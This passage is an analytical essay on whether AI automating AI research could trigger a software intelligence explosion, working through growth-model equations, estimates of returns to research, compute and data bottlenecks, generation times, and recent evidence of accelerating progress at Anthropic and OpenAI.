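*A* is software quality, a single measure of how good AI software is on fixed hardware, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. *E* is research effort, counted in effective researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is 0.5, doubling them multiplies the rate by about 1.4. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage rate of improvement halves each time software quality doubles.

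With full automation, the researchers are themselves AI software. If software quality doubles, the company has twice as much research effort, so *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where *c* is another constant, equal to k^λ. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is what "speed" means in this model:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

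If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the software gets better. If they are equal, the exponent is zero and the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, growth slows. Since *r* is λ/β, the growth rate rises when *r* is greater than 1.

The step from *A* to *E* holds if better software halves the computing power each AI researcher needs, because the company can then run twice as many. It is less certain when companies make training more efficient, because they use those gains mostly to build more capable systems. The paper assumes that research effort still rises in proportion, and calls this "potentially questionable". The estimates of *r* it uses are based on training efficiency, so they fall under the less certain case.

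In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works through the same equation and points out that if *A* measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. Ord thinks the model is therefore something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also make their successors cleverer whenever that was more useful than making them cheaper.

### A year's progress in five weeks

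In their example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each time software quality doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training. The second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. The authors round this up to nine and add up the times:

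4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At ten times the speed, a year's progress at today's pace takes a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

The five-week figure describes the pace at the end of the 17 months, and most of the acceleration comes late. Over the whole period, software would advance as much as it would in a little over three years at today's pace, which averages just over twice the current speed.

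"Progress" here also means software progress, because the model holds hardware constant, whereas much of today's AI progress comes from companies buying more chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later simulation from Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. If so, software improving ten times as fast on a fixed stock of chips would make AI overall improve about five times as fast, and a year's progress at the recent pace would take about ten weeks.

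In another way the example is cautious, because it starts at today's pace and assumes that adding millions of new researchers makes no immediate difference. Eth and Davidson guessed that full automation might immediately cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the doubling time started at one month instead of 4.5, progress would be ten times as fast in less than four months.

The formula alone would predict a much larger jump. With λ = 1.40, a workforce a thousand times as large makes progress about 16,000 times as fast on the first day. That is implausible, and the authors avoid the problem by starting from the measured pace. But it is a reason not to trust the formula for huge increases in research effort, which the loop soon produces anyway. The authors note that economists have checked such models mainly against growth of a few per cent a year.

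### Changing the numbers

A λ of 1.40 is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, even though researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. Ord explains that λ is at most 1 in the standard version of the model. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who produced the estimates, call values like 1.40 unrealistic, but they hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone.

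But the timetable depends on the difference between λ and β, so a reliable estimate of their ratio, *r*, wouldn't be enough to predict the dates. If λ is 1 and β is 0.72, *r* is the same as in the example, but progress takes 23 months to become ten times as fast. The table shows this case and several others, each starting with a doubling that takes 4.5 months.

| λ and β | λ − β | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenfold speed after | Infinity after |
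|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 and 1.01 (the published example) | 0.39 | 1.39 | 76% as long | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1.00 and 0.72 | 0.28 | 1.39 | 82% as long | 23 months | 26 months |
| 1.00 and 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 87% as long | 31 months | 35 months |
| 1.00 and 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | equally long | never | never |
| 1.00 and 1.20 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 115% as long | never | never |

If the difference is 0.2 instead of 0.39, reaching tenfold speed takes about 31 months, more than a year longer. If it is −0.2, software improvement slows down instead of speeding up. The first five doublings take 30 months, and by then software is improving at half today's pace.

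The last column comes from adding up an endless series of doublings, each taking less time than the one before. In the published example, the total is 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. The formula therefore makes AI software infinitely good two months after the pace reaches a year's progress in five weeks. The authors concede that this is impossible, because researchers must solve some problems one after another and hardware can run only so fast.

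Ord explains that the equation reaches infinity because it treats feedback as continuous, so that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. Real AI systems improve in rounds, in which researchers find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. If a round can never be shorter than, say, a day, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period, and the result is finite however much each round adds. Progress could still speed up enormously. Ord argues that models with rounds normally produce growth that keeps accelerating without ever reaching infinity.

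The early part of the curve may still be accurate even though its end is impossible. Physicists and economists often use equations that work well over a limited range. But the formula always reaches tenfold speed when nine-tenths of the time to infinity has passed, so the five-week figure comes from fairly near the end. The ninth doubling in the example takes only about 15 days. We could know *r* and still not know whether a company could test, train and deploy improvements that quickly.

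There must also be a limit to how good software can get on a given set of chips, and *r* has to fall below 1 before AI reaches it. Nobody knows where that limit is, but Eth and Davidson argue that there is plenty of room for improvement by comparing AI training with human learning. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood. The largest training runs in early 2025 used nearly a hundred times as many, and Eth and Davidson expected future systems to use far more. In the published example, software must become about 360 times better before progress is ten times as fast, so matching the brain's efficiency would not have been quite enough for the systems of 2025. It might be enough for later ones, and software could probably become more efficient than the brain.

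### Where the estimates of *r* come from

Ho and Whitfill published their estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI. If software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* can be estimated by dividing the first rate by the second. Eth and Davidson give a crude example from computer science as a whole. The median type of algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. That gives an *r* of about 4, which they advise readers to treat with particular caution.

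Ho and Whitfill did this more carefully for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured software progress by how fast algorithms had improved, and research effort by the number of papers published in each field. They had only an average rate of improvement for each field, not yearly figures, so they used a statistical method that gives a range of plausible values for *r*. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest was for language models.

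The estimates are uncertain. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.069 to 3.212, so its lower end is just above the threshold of 1. The intervals for computer vision (0.727 to 2.094) and reinforcement learning (0.380 to 2.708) include values below 1. Chan and colleagues give these intervals in a note, while the main text calls the uncertainty "substantial" and then gives the five-week figure. Three central estimates above 1 are some evidence for an explosion, but they share a method and a way of counting researchers, so an error in either could affect all three.

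Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, which Chan and colleagues do not mention. They estimated how fast OpenAI's staff and compute had grown since the launch of ChatGPT, and gave compute two-thirds of the weight because that is roughly its share of research spending. Measured as continuous rates, compute grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and the efficiency of language models by 1.1. Total research inputs therefore grew by about 1.15, which gives an *r* of about 0.96, slightly below the threshold even before any allowance for compute that has stopped growing. The method has its own flaw, since OpenAI also benefits from research done elsewhere, but it seems to deserve as much attention as counting papers.

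Eth and Davidson had earlier collected a broader set of estimates, many of them also from Epoch AI. The central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for a standard kind of optimisation problem, 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles, and 0.8 for computer chess. They considered image recognition the most relevant to the best AI systems. Their overall best guess was between 1 and 4, partly because they thought the data left out important kinds of progress.

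### Why the true value could be lower or higher

The strongest reason to expect a lower value is that compute and software improved together throughout the period, so some of the gains that look like better software may have depended on bigger computers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small modern model, removed well-known improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten, whereas an earlier analysis had estimated that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

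The biggest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The gain grew with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At the scale of the largest systems of 2017, it would have needed about 77 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to this change and to a better way of dividing compute between larger models and more data. Their own models were tiny, with fewer than 30 million adjustable parameters, so the figures for large systems are extrapolations.

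During an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, a company would keep the software gains it already had, but it could no longer rely on its best ideas becoming more valuable each year as it added computers. The effect on *r* could be decisive. In the published example, *r* is 1.39, and the true value would be 1 if growth in compute accounted for about 28% of the measured software progress. For language models, where the central estimate is about 1.9, the share would have to be nearly half. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this bias makes *r* look too high, but they don't adjust their example for it.

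Counting papers or their authors could distort *r* in either direction, because ideas move between fields. The transformer uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision. A count of language researchers misses the people who did that work, while a count that includes all of computer vision adds many people who contributed nothing to language models. The effect on *r* depends on how fast the missing group grew. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than the companies did. If so, adding it to their figures for OpenAI would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise *r*.

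The estimates also leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as further training for particular skills, better instructions, and programs that let a model use tools or divide a task into steps. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single such improvement often raised performance in some area as much as using five times the training compute would. They thought that including these gains might double *r* and that including new capabilities might double it again, which would make the central estimates far too low.

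Capabilities could count for even more if, as Chan and colleagues suggest, a crowd of mediocre researchers can't replace one outstanding one. Making AI researchers cleverer would then increase research effort by more than the model assumes. But Ho and Whitfill argue that if intelligence is what matters, the software side of the calculation should measure intelligence too, and intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency. The greater value of each improvement would raise *r* and the slower rate of improvement would lower it, but there are hardly any data on either.

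Whitfill and Tom Cunningham had modelled the feedback from AI to AI research with seven other economists before writing a note on it for METR in July 2026. The note describes the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of that feedback. They call their numbers very loose and a first draft. They also find none of the proposed obstacles convincing enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

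### Can millions of researchers work at once?

Even an accurate value of *r* might not be enough to predict how fast research would speed up. The growth model allows for some waste when many people work at the same time, but it assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. In the model, enough researchers could therefore make any discovery almost instantly. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, and each step depends on the one before.

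At any time, a field can use only so much research effort. Better tools can raise that limit. In Anthropic's agent teams, for example, several AI agents coordinate on a project. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and adds them to the model as something that has to improve along with everything else.

If it improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, an *r* above 1 still leads to an explosion. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI software improves, an explosion happens later. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation might speed up progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely. An *r* above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion, although an *r* below 1 still rules one out on fixed hardware.

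AI systems that do research have some advantages over human researchers. A company can start a new one that already knows everything its colleagues know, without years of training, and they can share code and results. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement in coordination when AI systems replace human researchers. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and a hundred copies of Einstein might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did.

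Hardly anyone has measured how fast the limit rises, although the experiment seems feasible. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat one another's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much larger a group could get before that happened.

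## Could computing power, data or slow experiments hold it back?

The growth model behind the five-week figure leaves out compute and data. It also assumes full automation and continuous improvement, so in the model no task needs a person and no training run takes three months. Chan and colleagues discuss these limits separately and conclude that an explosion could overcome them. But they say the evidence is mixed for compute and indirect for hard-to-automate tasks, and that they have no direct evidence on slow processes.

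### Compute for experiments

AI researchers find improvements mostly by training a model with and without some change and comparing the results, which takes compute. In a software-driven explosion, the number of AIs doing research would grow while the stock of chips stayed the same, so each would have less and less compute for experiments. They could make up for some of this by designing experiments more carefully or dropping weak ideas before testing them, but how much is disputed.

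Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how much a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. Suppose researchers' salaries double and the price of compute stays the same. If the company then uses four times as much compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If it uses twice as much, the elasticity is 1, and if it keeps the old mix, the elasticity is 0. An elasticity above 1 means that plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, the inputs are more like taxis and drivers, where extra drivers are no use without extra taxis.

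The table applies the standard formula, with equal weight on compute and labour, to a company that gains researchers but no compute.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 100 times as many researchers | With 10,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | just under 2 times | just under 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

If the elasticity is below 1, adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that software progress could then become explosive only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

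To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data from between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, salaries and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. When they counted raw compute, their estimate was 2.58, because companies used far more compute per employee as it became cheaper. When they instead counted *near-frontier experiments*, meaning how many experiments close to the size of its main training runs a company could run with its research compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

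The results differ so much because training runs grew enormously over the period. If useful experiments had to grow with them, each experiment became more expensive even relative to salaries, yet companies still spent a rising share of their money on experiments, as they would if they couldn't replace experiments with people. If small experiments were good enough, companies were instead replacing labour with cheap compute.

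With a fixed stock of chips, computing power would still limit research. Training runs would stop growing, but a growing number of AI researchers would have to share the same number of near-frontier experiments. Better algorithms alone wouldn't remove this limit, because they make compute go further by the same proportion for experiments and for training.

The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Researchers already use *scaling laws*, formulas that predict a large model's performance from the results of much smaller ones. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale, so a small test would have shown that the transformer was better while badly underestimating its value. If experiments a thousandth of the size are reliable, a company can run a thousand of them in place of one, but that is a one-time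 gain. To escape the limit on computing power for good, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly achieve this.

Neither elasticity estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was a third of the company's training compute every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is doubtful because, if raw compute were the right thing to count, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed it completely.

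The first estimate also falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices another way. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. Even so, with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would put the ceiling at around 300 times the starting research effort, compared with only twice for an elasticity of 0.5. A compute limit could therefore still allow a long acceleration first.

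Experiments also compete with other uses of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, treats experiments, training and running AI researchers as separate uses of compute, and a shortage of compute for any of them could weaken the loop. A company that used all its chips to run millions of automated researchers would have none left to test their ideas.

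### Data

Language models have learned mostly from internet text and from examples that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are more capable than they are.

Models can get around the data shortage in mathematics and coding because a program can check their answers and reinforcement learning can use the result as its reward, so nobody has to write out a solution. Parts of AI research work the same way, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model learns faster.

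Feedback is slower, noisier or more expensive in biology than in software. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that drug discovery and chipmaking need physical processes for testing, whereas almost every stage of software development happens on computers. In software, an AI system can go from idea to test thousands of times without a physical experiment.

A shortage of biological data would not stop the feedback loop, because the loop depends on skill at AI research. It would probably make an explosion uneven, with AI systems far ahead of people in mathematics, programming and AI design but slower to improve at developing drugs.

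Open-ended work is a bigger problem for the loop because AI research includes some of it. A program can measure whether a model learns faster, but can't easily determine whether a research direction deserves a year of effort. Ord suggests that with current methods, performance may level off wherever there is no clear way to rate the output, even with effectively unlimited compute. If research judgement is one of those areas, the shortage of good feedback would slow the loop.

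### When the slowest task sets the pace

Amdahl's law implies that the tasks AI can't do limit how much it can speed up the whole job. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this idea to the entire economy and argues that such tasks, which it calls weak links, limit a growth explosion. As AI labour becomes abundant, each extra AI worker adds less, because output then depends on the tasks that only people can do.

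But the share of tasks that only people can do could fall. Cutting it from 5% to 1% raises the maximum speedup from twentyfold to a hundredfold, and cutting it to 0.1% raises the maximum to a thousandfold. If the share halved every six months, the maximum would double just as often. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research with a human share that can fall. In the model, efficiency gains let a company run more AI labour on the same chips, while capability gains also reduce the human share. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

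Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, studied how bottlenecks and rapid automation interact across several fields. In their model, advances in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. They prove that growth becomes explosive, heading for infinity in finite time, if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. The result holds even with bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

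Their most striking numbers come from a simpler version of the model. In that version, automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Fully automating software research, along with 5% of tasks elsewhere, would lead to infinite output within six years. Both results assume an elasticity of 1 between tasks, so abundant work on some tasks can always make up for scarce work on others. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, the economists acknowledge that this assumption rules out bottlenecks, which they believe are important. Neither result is therefore evidence that AI research could get past its hardest tasks.

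The proof that allows for bottlenecks is more relevant, but it depends on the speed of automation, which nobody has measured for AI research as a whole. The proof also includes better chips and reinvested profits, so it doesn't show that software alone would be enough. Chan and colleagues cite it only as indirect evidence and say there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how strongly they will constrain progress.

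Automation might also slow down as it nears completion. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI needs data to take over new tasks. The share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks so slowly that each halving takes longer than the last. The economy still grows explosively because companies can keep adding capital, but that would do little to sustain an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

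### Is research too messy to automate?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks the hardest tasks are central to AI research. His *State of play of AI progress* (2025) responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research as much as a hundredfold within a few years. Lambert argues that this could happen only if computing efficiency and the difficulty of implementing ideas were the only obstacles. AI systems are good at improving efficiency and implementing ideas because progress on both is easy to score.

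Much of the remaining work can't be measured by a score. Researchers look through data, build up intuitions and choose expensive training runs on a hunch. Lambert's example is Tülu 3, a language model whose developers found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find and doubts that step-by-step optimisation would have led to it. On this view, trial and error can make a model a bit better, but it wouldn't have given anyone the idea of training GPT-3. Lambert also expects companies to keep most of their scarce compute for fairly predictable improvements to the next model instead of giving it to AI researchers.

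Defenders of the scenario reply that it relies on more than faster coding. In the scenario, AI systems that automate all the engineering speed up research about fivefold. The larger speedups come from later systems that beat people at the whole job, including the messy parts. Under the scenario's assumptions, human researchers working without AI would need about five years to get from the first kind of system to the second. Companies could also train judgement by rewarding a model when it correctly predicts the result of a training run or when its idea improves another model. And if AI researchers made chips much more productive, they would soon save more compute than they used.

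This answers the objection that the scenario overlooks messy research, but it doesn't show that AI systems can acquire the judgement. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which language models were sometimes more accurate than experts at predicting which research ideas would work. But in Anthropic's test of next steps, the AI judge seldom preferred the models' suggestions when the researcher had chosen well. Part of Lambert's case has weakened since 2025. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, from March 2026, accepts that superhuman coding assistants have overturned many earlier claims about what it takes to build large models. It still argues that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff.

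### Steps that take time

Even fully automated research would have to wait for models to train, and the main training run for a leading model can take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, researchers would have to make two and a half years' worth of progress with each three-month run, without help from the models that would normally have come in between.

Companies can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving a model after its main training run. They can also make training more efficient. If training became four times as efficient, a three-month run would take about three weeks, but the model would be no better. To get a better model, the company would have to give up some of that speed. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

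More chips would not remove the waiting either. Trammell explains that many calculations in a training run or experiment depend on the results of earlier ones. Extra chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but shortening each one takes better technology, such as faster chips. Researchers also have to use the results of one experiment to choose the next, because they can't try every possible model at once. Even if each adjustable number in a ten-trillion-parameter model could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models. Storing them all would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

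Ord shows mathematically how much these delays matter. He calls the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop the *generation time*. AI capability can reach infinity in finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before: 6 months, then 3, then 1.5. Infinitely many rounds then take 24 months in total. If the rounds instead take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and so on, with each length equal to 12 months divided by the round number, the total grows without limit, even though the rounds still shrink towards zero.

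The size of the improvement in each round matters little. Adding the same small amount every time is enough to reach infinity on the first schedule, while even enormous gains are not enough on the second. Ord thinks real generation times are highly unlikely to be able to come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can take just seconds to rewrite the program that gives it tools and instructions, but those improvements would probably soon run out without changes to the model itself. Better methods for the main training run take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades.

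Growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. In one of Ord's examples, a measure of AI capability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would be about 310 times higher after a year, whereas steady growth of 10% a month would roughly triple it. In the second year it would rise another 260,000-fold. It would still be finite on every date, whereas in the usual growth model any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by a particular date.

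Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Progress would accelerate while automation shortened the generation time, then settle into steady exponential growth at a much faster rate, and finally level off as AI approached some limit. The middle phase could be extremely disruptive. If AI research ran ten times as fast, without accelerating further, a decade of progress would happen every year.

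### What data would settle it

Better figures on compute would be the easiest to get, because the companies already have them. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Those figures would replace the assumption that research always uses a third as much compute as training. It would also help to know how large the experiments behind each successful improvement were, and how accurately they predicted its effect at full size. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity directly.

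To test whether a shortage of data would limit progress, researchers could train a model only on tasks with checkable answers and then have experts judge whether its open-ended research had improved. A large improvement would suggest that the supply of human examples matters less than it seems. Biology would need a separate test, in which the model predicted the results of laboratory experiments that nobody had yet run.

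Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) identifies three things to measure about hard tasks: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Anthropic's index of AI-led work is mainly relevant to the share of tasks. Companies could also record which tasks still need a person, how long they are held up as a result, and how quickly the number of such tasks falls.

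Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Growth rates alone can't distinguish an explosion from a temporary burst, because a few months of accelerating progress are compatible with both. Generation times would help by indicating how much shorter the next round can still become.

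## Is AI progress already accelerating?

AI progress has very probably sped up since 2024, and at Anthropic the pace may have doubled in the past year. That alone would not amount to an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues write that the productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the threshold for one, but newer systems are likely approaching it. They cite one study for this, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists.

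### The 15% threshold

The economists ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if a company kept its staff and compute constant. They multiply three quantities: how strongly algorithms improve in response to research effort, how much research effort grows as models become more capable, and how much more capable models become as algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

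To measure capability, the economists use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In past data, doubling the efficiency of algorithms added about 4.5 points. They also assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, a model that scores 4.5 points higher must therefore double a company's research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

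Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. In this model, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI saved engineers any time. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they estimated in the company's survey, the gain is about 9% per point. They would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

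On these figures, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself. Even at exactly half, AI could double the pace of progress while companies keep adding people and chips, though progress would slow again if they stopped. For example, if a company hires more people and makes its algorithms slightly more efficient, the better AI that results adds a second gain half as large, then a third half as large again, and so on, for a total of twice the original gain.

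### How firm is the estimate?

The 9% could be too high, because Anthropic's staff probably overestimated their productivity and their working time is only one input to research. It could also be too low, because it is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so a late surge is plausible.

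The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have improved and how fast research effort has grown. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of algorithmic progress and use the lowest of the field-wide estimates. The table applies their formula to three of the listed estimates. The last row assumes, for illustration, that research effort is growing fivefold a year.

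| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Growth in research effort per year | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |

A gain of 9% per point is already enough if algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, but far too low if research effort grows fivefold. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the threshold still lies ahead, and equally weak evidence that AI is close to it.

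Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee an explosion either. The economists expect AI to help with some parts of building a model much more than others, so growth could speed up for a while and then slow. For example, if the code that runs a model's calculations already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast. The acceleration could also be narrow, with AI systems getting rapidly better at optimising algorithms and other checkable tasks while improving slowly at most of the work that people pay for.

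### Naam's case against an explosion

On 27 September, the day before the warning, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam used the economists' model to argue that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, 2026). By the arithmetic above, his range implies that AI has made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since early 2025, rather than four times.

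That is a fairly reasonable guess. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Much of the difference between Naam's view and the warning may therefore depend on how much one believes Anthropic's staff.

Naam also makes four broader arguments, which the economics writer Noah Smith summarised in November. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they are that:

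- AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, judging by OpenAI's data.
- Each increase in capability should speed up research by less than the one before.
- Faster progress will take exponentially more compute and money.
- There is no sign yet that AI progress is accelerating.

The point about short tasks applies to current AI, whose abilities are changing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March.

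The argument about resources has better support. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, as Smith reports, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. An intelligence explosion could still happen, but AI research by AI would have to make up for this growing difficulty. By Cunningham's figures, research effort has had to triple every year to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate.

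Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating depends partly on the measure and scale used to chart it. A tenfold increase in the effective compute used to train a model adds about 15 points to its ECI score. If a company achieved that increase every year, its ECI scores would rise in a straight line while its effective compute grew exponentially. Similarly, time horizons that double at a steady rate form a straight line on a logarithmic scale but an increasingly steep curve on an ordinary one. Naam converts ECI scores into time horizons and compares measured progress with the *AI 2027* scenario, so the result depends partly on the conversion.

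This objection mostly does not apply to Naam's estimate of the loop's strength. If Epoch AI divided each ECI point into ten smaller ones, the threshold would fall from 15% to 1.5% per point and the measured gain from 9% to 0.9%, so the loop would be just as far from sustaining itself.

Naam accepts that he could be wrong, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

### What the trends show

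Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did find strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of capability it examined. It fitted several kinds of curve to the measures, including straight lines and curves that get steeper over time, then checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting.

Epoch AI attributes this to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People came up with that method, so the acceleration doesn't require a feedback loop. It might also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of spending on compute. A company can increase a small training budget a hundredfold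 fairly quickly, but not one that already uses much of the company's compute.

METR's study of Anthropic from the inside provides more direct evidence of feedback. Since October 2025, scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it. If so, Anthropic's models are improving about 1.7 times as fast as they would without AI's help.

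The doubling is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for that gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

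A few models can also strongly affect such a trend. When Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only about one point above the line. That is weak evidence against an acceleration, because Anthropic had already built a more capable model, Mythos Preview.

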